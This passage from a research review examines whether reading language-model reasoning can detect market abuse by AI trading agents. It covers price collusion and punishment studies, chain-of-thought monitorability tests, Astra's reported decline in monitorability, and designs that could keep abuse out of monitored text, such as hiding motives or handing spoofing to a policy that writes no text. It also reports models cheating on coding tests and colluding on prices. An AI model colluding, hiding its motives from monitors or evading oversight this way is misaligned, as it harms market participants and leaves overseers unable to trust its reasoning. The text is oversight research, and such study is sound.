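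The open-weight agents mentioned price wars but never retaliated. These mentions were most frequent in Qwen3-8B when it reasoned, appearing in 16% of its responses. The keyword search may exaggerate the mismatch because it counts a stated wish to avoid a price war the same as a threat to start one. Even so, a monitor that flagged such language would have flagged agents that did not retaliate.

Tran and Yu took the protocol for these tests from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2026) by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. The agents in that study ran on GPT-4 and rewrote two files every period, one for plans and one for insights. As Tran and Yu describe the study, Fish and her co-authors inferred punishment from what the agents wrote, from restarting them with implanted plans, and from the way a firm's price followed its rival's previous price.

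That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. In the original study, the coefficient of a firm's price on its rival's last price was 0.10 under one prompt and 0.02 under another. It was 0.21 when Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b to care only about current profit, which gave it no reason to punish. Implanting plans tests more directly whether text affects prices, because the researcher changes the text and observes what follows. Tran and Yu did not separate GPT-5.2's own tendencies from the influence of its plan files, so the written rule may have caused the matching or merely described it.

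What models said and what they did differed most among traders. Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders in the Kyle market send each other one message per period. Between 79% and 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but none threatened punishment, and no trader responded when another deviated. The traders already traded more aggressively than competitive traders without messages. Messaging moved them even further from cartel behavior, as they traded more aggressively still and lost several times what competitive traders would have earned.

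### Can reasoning be accurate and the prices collusive?

A monitor has more to read when agents must write out their reasoning before setting each price. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, prompted nine models to do this for 300 rounds of the same pricing game, then measured two aspects of how well the text matched the prices.

The structure score compares two lists. Another language model listed the causal claims in each agent's reasoning, such as a claim that the rival's price affects the agent's profit. Statistical tests on the market data then identified which of those variables helped predict one another. A score of 1 means the two lists agree. The intent measure compares the agent's text with its actions. A word list classified each round's text as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and a comparison with the rival's previous price classified each round's action the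 same way. A divergence of 0 means the text and actions had the same mix of categories over the session.

| Model | Reported collusion score | Recalculated score | Structural match | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

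The collusion score should be 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, but the reported figures for two firms appear too high. Lee and Park use 0.183 and 0.316 for these profits, whereas the demand formula above gives 0.223 and 0.337. Their most profitable rounds score 1.16, which should be impossible but is the score this error would produce. The recalculated column uses the corrected profits. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still priced well above the competitive level, and Haiku 4.5 priced barely above it. The five open-weight models not in the table earned less than the competitive profit.

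Across all nine models, structural match had no significant relation to collusion. GPT-5 most accurately described which variables moved together and still kept prices up, including with three firms. An agent can correctly write that its rival's price affects its own whether it intends to undercut that rival or cooperate with it, so checking for inaccurate reasoning would be a poor way to look for collusion.

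The paper's subtitle goes further, claiming that chain-of-thought monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. Lee and Park did not run a monitor, so they measured no detection rate. They also write that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. Tran and Yu cite the paper as showing that monitoring misses collusion, which is more than the experiment established.

The evidence that the Claude models' text reveals coordination is also uncertain. The method counts a price as cooperative only if it exceeds the rival's last price by more than a small tolerance. Two firms that both hold the monopoly price would count as neutral, so a low divergence could mean that their text was mostly neutral too. The measure also compares the mix over a whole session rather than round by round, so an agent could write about cooperation in one half, raise prices in the other, and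 still score a perfect match.

### Sellers who plan together and sell at ordinary prices

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a monitor. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds in a market where either side could post offers. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In every round, GPT-4.1-mini read each seller's planning text, but not the messages between sellers, and scored it for coordination from 1 (none) to 4 (high).

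Sellers who could not send messages still showed some cooperative tendencies in their planning, but after the first ten rounds they did not ask for more than the competitive price. A monitor would have found signs of coordination with little or no effect on buyers. The average trade prices were:

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 |
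| Messages allowed, with a warning that an overseer reads them | $86.24 |
| Messages allowed, with pressure from the chief executive for profit | $96.26 |
| Messages allowed, with both the warning and the pressure | $96.16 |

With messages allowed, the confidence interval for the price is $88.06 to $92.87, which includes $90. Pressure from the chief executive had a much larger effect. When the chief executive's message threatened to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy margins, coordination scores were very high from the start, and the planning text was consistent with the prices. The warning about the overseer was associated with lower prices when sellers were under no pressure, but it made almost no difference when they were under pressure.

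### Two kinds of error, unequally supported

Reading the agents' text can lead to false alarms about collusion or to missed collusion, but these experiments give much stronger evidence of false alarms. Agents repeatedly wrote about price wars or acting together and did not follow through, which the deviation test could check directly for Tran and Yu's agents. The clearest miss is the cheater-trained pair, which enforced high prices without any written reasoning. This shows that a language model can learn such simple enforcement without writing out its reasoning, but not that a model which reasons at length would enforce a cartel without mentioning it in the text.

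The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, each faced a single rival, and most designs had only a few runs. The markets had no order book, so none of these models could have learned to spoof. The enforcing rule was also very simple, since it only copies a number already in the prompt. Larger models in richer markets might learn strategies that require more reasoning, and the price war suggests that small models miss some profitable strategies because they rarely try them.

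## When must a language model reason in text, and does that text reveal its motives?

A language model must reason in text when a task needs more consecutive steps than the model can carry out before producing its next word. Researchers can estimate that limit, and for the newest models it is higher than they expected. But even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer.

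### Why text can be part of the computation

A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, it runs a forward pass, in which the text so far goes through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the layer below, and the top layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, a pass has the same number of consecutive steps however hard the question is, although the model can do a lot of work in parallel within each step.

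Writing gets around this limit because each new token becomes an input to the next pass, which starts again at the bottom layer. Suppose a question takes 12 look-ups, each dependent on the one before, and a model can manage four in one pass. The model can't answer in a single pass, but it can finish in three if it writes down the results of the fourth and eighth look-ups, since each pass can start from the last result written. The model needs those written results to reach the answer, so they are part of the computation.

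Later passes can also read internal results that earlier passes stored. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, this doesn't extend the chain of steps, because each layer reads only what the same layer stored earlier. Information can return to a lower layer only through the written token, which enters the next pass at the first layer.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this argument quantitative with a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that a person can read, counted in simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers counts as three steps, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. For Gemma 3, a family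 of Google models, the upper bound is 4,490 steps for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the prompt length adds only 20 steps to the largest model's upper bound.

The bound counts arithmetic steps, and recalling a single fact may take a great many of them, so we can't tell from the bound how many look-ups a model can chain together. The bound also depends on the analyst's judgement of what counts as readable. If people could not understand the written tokens, the model could use them to continue its hidden reasoning.

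The theory suggests that planning from scratch is hard in one pass. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general planning problem in a Markov decision process, the kind of problem Bellman's equation describes. But a trained policy may not need to plan when it acts. The market maker's table of action values stored the results of planning done during training, so the program only had to look them up.

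### What can models do without writing anything?

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal study, measures how many steps fit into a pass. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both had to answer at once, and OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. Several of the questions ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor gave his name to a city's airport, and the questions differ in how directly they identify the city:

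| How the question identifies the city | Astra's accuracy | Sol's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital furthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as expected if it can chain only a limited number of steps. Gaps in its knowledge could explain part of the fall, but probably not the drop in the last row, since a model that knows the other facts presumably knows where Einstein was born. The study estimates that Astra can chain four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. This estimate is rough, since it comes from only 24 questions and has no error bars.

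Another way to measure the same ability is by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon without a chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Earlier models managed two or three minutes, and the same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that the horizon would reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade. The new estimate is uncertain because Astra gets nearly everything right on many of the tasks. Removing those tasks lowers the estimate to 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the model's best results.

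However, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps it requires. Astra misses trivia questions that people who know the relevant facts could answer in under two minutes. A two-minute puzzle in which each step depends on the one before may require more sequential steps than a half-hour task that a network can do largely in parallel.

Part of Astra's improvement may come from its design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers a report that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some layers more than once before producing a token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's hidden serial depth is not substantially larger than that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If that is right, Astra gets much more out of a similar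 number of steps. The multi-hop study suggests that repeating layers may help by giving the model several chances to recall a fact and letting it carry forward more information than fits in one token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, sees less of a change, arguing that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do and that a larger model would have the same effect.

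In some recurrent designs, early layers can read results that the deepest repetition stored during a previous pass, and this could matter more. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that information could then return to the early layers without going through the text. The model would still have to write tokens to get more passes, but the tokens could be filler, and a cap on repetitions per token would not limit the hidden reasoning in a whole answer. Pachocki has said that OpenAI will share more about Astra's architecture, which might show whether Astra has this feature. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a measure that companies could use to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

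### Is the text a computation or an explanation afterwards?

A model may also write reasoning that it does not need. If it could have given the same answer at once, the text may be a rationalization of an answer it had already computed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction between necessary and unnecessary reasoning to Emmons, Jenner and colleagues. In July 2025, they used it to explain why hints and biases had changed models' answers in earlier experiments without appearing in the models' reasoning. They argued that the models in those experiments did not need the reasoning, so nothing forced them to mention the hints or biases. When reasoning is a necessary computation, they claimed, a monitor can read it.

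Their own experiments supported the claim. When a model had to do several steps of arithmetic before it could act on a piece of information, the influence of that information always showed up in the text.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposes scoring ordinary reasoning on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on hard questions. But full coverage does not require the text to include everything that influenced the model. A trading model could write a complete argument for selling 40 contracts and omit whatever made it look for such an argument.

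The most extensive set of tests comes from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, in their paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a stated property of an agent's behaviour, and they test it in three ways:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something in the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
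- In process tests, they use problems with few possible solutions and ask whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- In outcome tests, they check the model's output for a property such as cheating and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models could be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. A test of reasoning about flattery was an exception, with very low scores. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) gives the overall score as roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The score is the share of cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 85% and clears 90% would score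 0.77.

Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. At the same level of ability, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly, but it costs more to run. OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning it wrote before answering, which was more informative than the answers.

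OpenAI explains these results by saying that training searches for reasoning that helps the model earn reward, so the text should contain the thinking that leads to the answer. This is a good reason to expect useful intermediate results in the text, but a much weaker reason to expect a motive there. As the earlier example of three sentences before a bid showed, a profit reward does not favour an honest explanation over a false one that leads to the same trade.

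### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues argue that "necessary" covers too many different cases. A model may need text to solve a task without needing it to handle the particular thing the monitor is looking for, such as the influence of a patient's age on a diagnosis. They distinguish four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

| Level | What the model needs text for | Example with a patient's age |
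|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model converts laboratory values in text, then takes age into account in a single pass |
| 2 | Applying the influence, which cannot act separately from the reasoning | Age subtly biases the written working |
| 3.m | At least m consecutive passes devoted mainly to the influence | The model has to reason about age at length |

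They also describe a model that cheats on a programming task. At Level 1, the model might need to reason in text to understand the task and realize that it cannot solve it honestly. It could then insert the expected test results into its program without further planning. A monitor would see real, necessary reasoning about a hard programming problem, and possibly nothing about the decision to cheat.

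### Measuring an influence that the model does not mention

To test for unmentioned influences, the researchers need to know how often an attribute affected the answer. They give the model the same case with and without the attribute, let it reason many times, and count how often it reaches a chosen answer. Let p₁₁ be the rate with the attribute and p₀₁ the rate without it. Then

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁)/p₁₁

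is the smallest share of the answers given with the attribute that must have depended on it. If the attribute makes the answer no more likely, R is 0.

Suppose a model reaches the correct diagnosis in 500 of 1,000 attempts when the prompt includes the patient's sex, and in 400 of 1,000 when it does not. Up to 400 of the 500 could have been correct without that information, so at least 100 depended on it, and R is 0.2. The true share may be higher. For example, a model might use a laboratory value whenever it is available, but get half as many cases right from other evidence when it is missing. R would be 0.5 even though the value influenced every answer.

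The monitorability score compares this bound with π, the share of the same answers in which the model's reasoning uses the attribute:

M = min(1, π/R)

If the model used the patient's sex in its written reasoning in only 10 of the 500 correct answers, π would be 0.02 and M would be 0.1. A score below 1 means the attribute influenced answers more often than the text shows. We can't tell from the score which answers it influenced, because the model's wording is partly random and any single answer might have changed by chance.

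Bürger and colleagues calculate two versions of the score. The Level 0 version includes every case in which the attribute raised the answer's probability by more than eight percentage points. The Level 1 version keeps only the cases where the model gives the answer less than 1% of the time when it cannot reason first. In those cases, the text can hardly be a rationalization of an answer the model already had.

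### A necessary chain of thought with a missing influence

The clearest failures came from a thyroid dataset, in which the model had to choose among ten conditions using 22 facts about each patient. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a field called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never used either, so both scores were close to zero. Sex and age also scored well below 1 in a second medical dataset, which had 48 possible diagnoses.

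The scores depend on another language model, which labeled whether each chain of thought used an attribute or only mentioned it. The distinction matters because models often copy out all the patient's details at the start and then use few of them. About 95% of 498 labels matched the researchers' own. The researchers also checked ten negative labels for each failure and agreed with all of them, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain the result.

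The researchers also tested whether the attribute could have acted at the last moment, after the necessary reasoning was finished. They took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They then added the attribute to the prompt, kept the text and the model's internal record of it fixed, and asked for an answer immediately. If the model could apply the attribute at the end, adding it late should have had about as much effect as including it from the start. It had about 7% of that effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Bürger and colleagues conclude that the attributes mostly acted through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or above.

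That conclusion seems likely, but the test has a weakness. By the chosen point, the model had already settled on an answer, and the arguments already in its text may have outweighed a fact introduced late. The researchers chose the earliest such point to limit this problem. The result also doesn't show how the attribute affected the reasoning. It might have influenced many passes slightly or changed a single early decision.

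Some of this may be harmless. The researchers suggest that the model might use different normal ranges for men and women when it reads a laboratory result without saying so, as a doctor's notes might. They also suggest that the attribute might subtly bias the reasoning, or that the model might reason about it internally without writing it down. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

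The largest of the four models tested had 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the biggest current models, and the tasks were benign. Researchers can remove a patient's sex from the prompt, but an intention to mislead other traders would come from the model's training, so the same test would need a comparable model without that intention. The score also doesn't penalize over-reporting, so a model that claimed to have used every attribute would score perfectly.

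### When nobody asks the model to hide anything

Duzan and Cooper Stickland found a similar gap in larger models. They added an irrelevant detail to a prompt and looked for cases where it changed the model's behaviour. For example, a user choosing between two flights might mention that one airline has been criticized for how it treats its workers. The user either told the model to act on the detail without mentioning it (the explicit version) or only brought it up in passing (the implicit version). A monitor based on GPT-5 was given the detail to look for and then read the model's reasoning.

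| Task | Monitor's detection rate, explicit | Monitor's detection rate, implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings, such as grading an essay | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | about 19% |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% |

(The 19% follows from the reported gap of 41 percentage points. In the multiple-choice task, the detail was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to example questions.)

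Models that were ordered to keep quiet often repeated those orders in their reasoning, where the monitor found them. The implicit versions used a passing remark instead, so the models had no orders to repeat. Scored the same way as Guan and colleagues' tests, these versions got 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81, and only the software task, at 0.81, matched the overall figure of 0.7 to 0.8. This is a problem for tests that rely on instructions to misbehave, because a trading policy that learns manipulation from profit receives no such instruction.

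When a developer's system prompt told models to base everyday choices on practical factors such as price and timing, detection fell from 16% to 5%, but the remark still changed their choices almost as often as before. A firm that told its trading model to explain orders only in terms of price and liquidity might similarly tidy up the model's written reasoning without changing its trades much.

The figures have limits. For the three Claude models, the monitor saw only a summary of the reasoning, so it may have missed influences that appeared in the full text. Some changes in behaviour may also have happened by chance, leaving no influence to detect, although the researchers screened out tasks where the model's choice was already unstable. The near-perfect detection in the software task shows that models often do write about a passing remark, but the study does not establish why.

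### Does longer reasoning about a motive make it visible?

Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will become readable at Level 3.m, when the model has to devote enough consecutive passes to it. This would explain why Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found no hidden influences, since their arithmetic tasks very likely required sustained work on the relevant information. Bürger and colleagues did not test this idea. They also limit it to certain conditions, including that training has not directly shaped what the reasoning looks like and that the model has little control over what it writes there.

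The closest test, an extra experiment by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, had mixed results. They replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. In a shortened example, the airline operates under licence from one company, which hires a second for ground handling, and the second was fined for withholding overtime pay. They checked that each model could follow its chains when it reasoned in text and mostly could not when it didn't. In everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 6% to 76%, but for Grok 3 Mini only from 31% to 33%.

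The necessary reasoning made the influence much easier to see, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. This may be because following a chain of facts and deciding to act on it are separate steps, and only the first needs text. A model could trace the airline's contractors in writing, call the result irrelevant, and choose the other airline anyway. In the rating tasks, some models discussed a detail and explicitly dismissed it, even though it had affected the scores they gave.

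Only a narrower version of the original claim holds. If a task is too hard for a single pass, a model with an ordinary architecture has to do some of its reasoning in the text. But the text may not reveal the model's motive, which may take little or no reasoning of its own. In Lee and Park's experiment, GPT-5 described the pricing game accurately while prices were well above the competitive level, which fits this pattern. A long and necessary chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model has no undisclosed motive.

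The amount of hidden reasoning may also grow. Most of the models had to use text once a chain reached six links, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached 15. A stronger model might be able to work out a motive in a single pass when a weaker one would have to do it in writing.

### The newest models are harder to monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that two large training runs had not meaningfully reduced monitorability, but warned that larger ones might. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller system card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output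 lengths.

OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests that deliberately pushed the model to avoid detection, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages within ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring for market supervisors, because the small models that learned to match a rival's price cuts did so without writing any reasoning.

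The cause of the decline is unclear. According to Fortune, Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture, but says there are ways to strengthen it. But according to the multi-hop study, greater intelligence alone does not explain how a model can do so many more steps without writing them down.

Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be. But if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, some of the difference could come from Astra writing down less evidence of misbehaviour.

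OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure of metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of only doing the task. In revisions dated 9 September, OpenAI renamed the measure "verbalized metagaming" to make clear that it counts only what appears in the chain of thought. The revised card also says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and the safety overview calls for ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the text.

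## Which kinds of market abuse need written reasoning?

A trading policy needs written reasoning to commit an abuse if it must work something out when it acts and cannot observe the answer or recall it from training. Nobody appears to have measured this for each kind of market abuse, so any ranking of them is inferred from experiments on trading policies and on language models in general. The inference depends on what the policy has to remember, how many dependent steps it must take to get from its observations to an order, and whether the situation came up in training.

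Memory matters because a language model that writes no reasoning can use only its input, meaning the prompt, its past orders and any notes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open-weight models to choose one of ten options in secret and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained the same text, so each model was in the same internal state every time and had no particular choice to remember. When he asked for the choice later, the answers ranged across all ten options. When the context already stated a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% probability. Similarly, a model without notes cannot pick a decoy account at random on Monday and remember it on Tuesday unless its orders reveal which one it picked.

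The number of dependent steps matters because one forward pass allows only a limited number, but training can make up for this limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a shallow circuit can compute anything if it stores the right answer for every possible input. However, each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of answers to store. A neural network can save space by treating similar situations alike, but it still needs training on situations similar enough to the ones it will face.

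| Abuse | What the trader must remember | Dependent steps per order | Met in training? | Is written reasoning needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing driven by the book and inventory | Nothing beyond the current book and holdings | About one | Many times | No |
| Pump-and-dump driven by time and holdings | Nothing beyond the time and holdings | About one | Many times | No |
| Copying a rival's last price | One visible number | About one | Many times | No |
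| Punishing a particular cheat for a set time | Who cheated, and when | Several | Sometimes | Depends on memory and practice |
| A new scheme across venues or accounts, or one with a cover story | Positions, earlier moves and earlier statements | Many | No | Probably, for now |

### Abuses that a policy can store as reactions

The market maker that Cartea and colleagues modelled can spoof with one stored action for each of its 33 situations. It doesn't have to remember placing the false order, because the imbalance in the order book is a record of it. A spoofer that leaves its false bid standing has to cancel it later, but it can find the bid in its list of open orders. Byrd's learning agent spoofed based on a few yes-or-no facts, without writing anything.

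The placement is less direct for language models, because the experiments that trained them on profit had no order book. A model with billions of parameters can certainly hold 33 reactions, but whether it would learn them from training on profit is an open question. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), two Claude models made markets in a simulated order book with reasoning switched off. No session triggered the rules for spoofing-like patterns, and every alert came from a model trading against its own standing order. But these models had not trained on profit in that market, and each session gave them only about a dozen decisions, so the result is weak evidence about how a model with long practice would behave.

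A pump-and-dump takes longer than a spoof but is no harder to compute. A simple rule, "buy until the last period, then sell everything", describes what Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent did, and the agent needed only the time, the price and its holdings. It may have discovered the scheme, or the reward formula may have pushed it into buying, but either way it carried out the schedule without text.

The choice of trade size is harder, because buying too much at a time turns the profit into a loss. A trader meeting the market for the first time would have to estimate how far its purchases move the price, add up the effect on later trades and compare the total with the cost. A trained policy can skip all of this because trial and error has already settled the amount. (A pump that relies on promotion does need text, but the text is for the victims.)

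Copying a rival's last price is the abuse with the best evidence that written reasoning isn't needed, because language models have done it with reasoning switched off. Tran and Yu note that the rule reuses a number already in the prompt, so the model does no arithmetic. The model also doesn't need to remember the original price cut, because the latest prices still reflect it. In Tran and Yu's first run, the firms kept copying each other, and eight periods after one firm's forced cut, its rival's price was still lower by 77% of the size of that cut.

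### Punishment lies between a reaction and a plan

Suppose three firms charge a high price, and each follows the rule that if one firm cuts its price, the other two will charge a low price for four periods and then return to the high price. A firm that sees low prices has to work out when prices first fell, identify who cut first, count the periods since then, compare the count with four, and set its price. Each step needs the result of the one before. A mistake about who cut first would lead the firm to punish a rival that was itself punishing the cut.

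Simpler rules can produce nearly the same effect. The Q-learners of Dou and colleagues reacted to any large price move, whoever had caused it, so they never had to identify the cheat. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes how to recognize punishment in learning agents that produce no text. Right after one agent deviates, the others compete harder, then gradually return to their earlier strategies as prices recover. An agent can do this by reacting to the latest prices, without tracking how long the punishment has lasted.

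Language models seem to need a record of the past to keep colluding. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), GPT-4 could reach tacit collusion on prices only when it had a scratchpad memory, a text it could reread in later periods. The paper's own experiments used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and it argues that such models' reasoning can replace the scratchpad. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had earned rewards for colluding continued at nearly the same level after the rewards stopped. Wiping both agents' memory at that point ended the collusion in every case.

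This is good evidence that the collusion depended on stored text, but weaker evidence that it depended on reasoning, since a plain list of past prices or messages is also stored text. The prompt that Tran and Yu gave their untrained traders listed the last 30 periods, which would cover most of what a punisher has to remember.

Their experiments with forced price wars come closest to separating the effect of practice from that of reasoning. Small models, still with reasoning off, learned to use the price war once the researchers forced it into their training. But in three of four runs, copies of the trained model used it only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. The copies settled at a price that the rival used in training never charged, and there they responded to a cut only by matching it once.

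So the models could carry out a punishment they had practised without writing any text, but they mostly failed to do so at an unfamiliar price. Reasoning might fix this, but it is not enough by itself, because at high reasoning effort GPT-5.2 punished price cuts and gpt-oss-20b did not. A price war in this game is a single low price, so none of the trained models had to count how long a punishment had lasted. A punishment that depends on who cheated and for how long therefore belongs in the middle of the ranking, with its exact place depending on how much the prompt shows and how much the model has practised.

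### New schemes and cover stories

A scheme that uses two markets can still be easy to compute. The bond trader in the CFTC's 2026 case bid for futures when selling bonds, and a policy could store that as one more reaction. The task gets harder when a policy must track combinations of conditions across markets. If a program tracked the tilt of the order book and its inventory separately on four venues, its 33 situations would become 33⁴, or about 1.2 million, and it would meet most of them rarely or never during training.

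A new scheme across several venues or accounts is the best candidate for an abuse that requires written reasoning. To devise one, a trading policy would have to work out which markets move which others, which account should trade first, and how large a position each account can carry, then check that the plan still works if an order fails to fill. A single forward pass handles such long chains of reasoning badly.

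That conclusion depends on the model. In December 2025, Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* found that, without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve maths problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes half the time. This time horizon had been doubling every nine months, and the later estimate for Astra is well ahead of that trend. Nobody has made the same measurement for trading schemes, but if one model has to plan a scheme in text, a later model might be able to carry it out without writing anything.

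Even when a trading policy needs to write out its plan, the plan can leave out the motive. If the policy wrote "wait until the futures price has risen, then sell the bonds from the second account", a monitor would learn the order of the trades but would still have to work out why the policy expected the futures price to rise.

Cover stories also vary in how much reasoning they need. A denial takes one word, but a fuller explanation has to be checked against the trades already made, last week's report and what the listener already knows, and each check can force a change in the story. The finished story will always be in writing, since it is addressed to somebody. But it is meant to mislead that person, so an overseer who reads only the story will see a legitimate reason for the trade.

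### How practice, speed and division of labour shift the boundary

Training may turn a planned abuse into a habit. Early in training, a model might reason its way to a scheme and earn a profit, and the update would then strengthen both the reasoning and the order. After enough repetitions, the model may give the same order from the market state alone. If the developer also rewards short answers, reasoning that is no longer needed would lower the model's reward, so it could disappear while the abuse continues. Nobody has demonstrated this whole sequence in a trading model. The forced price wars show that a model can learn a habit of doing something it almost never did before training, even if it never writes down a reason.

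Habits often break when the surroundings change, which helps an investigator. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money values by ten, two of the seven cheater-trained pairs that had held high prices stopped doing so, as did all three pairs trained with PPO.

Speed is a simpler limit on written reasoning. At 100 tokens a second, a model could write 50 tokens, or about two sentences, in each half-second step of the market-making model, and nothing in a millisecond. Abuse at millisecond speed therefore has to rely on reactions stored in advance. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) accordingly propose controls that sit beside each trading model and act within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to read an explanation first.

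Market abuse that happens too fast for written reasoning can still be planned in writing beforehand. A language model could spend an hour overnight designing a rule, then hand it to a program that applies it the next day in microseconds. The model would have needed written reasoning to design the rule, but the program would trade without producing any. An investigator who kept only the records from trading hours would therefore miss the plan.

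Dividing the work between models can put the abuse in a part of the system that produces no text. In the hybrid design, a language model writes an ordinary instruction to sell, and a text-free policy has learned to post false bids before selling. The language model's reasoning may be necessary for deciding how much to sell, but it plays no part in the spoofing. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) tested a language model acting directly as a trader, but notes that in practice such models may instead supply inputs to other trading models, and that a misleadingly framed message could distort those inputs.

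Safety training in the language model would not necessarily prevent manipulation. In experiments by Nandi and colleagues, one language model refused all 240 requests to devise a spoofing schedule, but search methods that use no text, and cannot refuse, found schedules that evaded the simulator's conduct rules. The refusals came from one model and one wording of the request, so another model might have complied.

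In a system that combines a planner that writes instructions with a text-free trading policy, whether the abuse needs written reasoning depends on which component computes the misleading step. One test is to replace the text-free policy with an honest execution program while the planner keeps writing the same instructions. If the false bids stop, the planner's text was not part of the abuse.

### What happened when researchers took the text away

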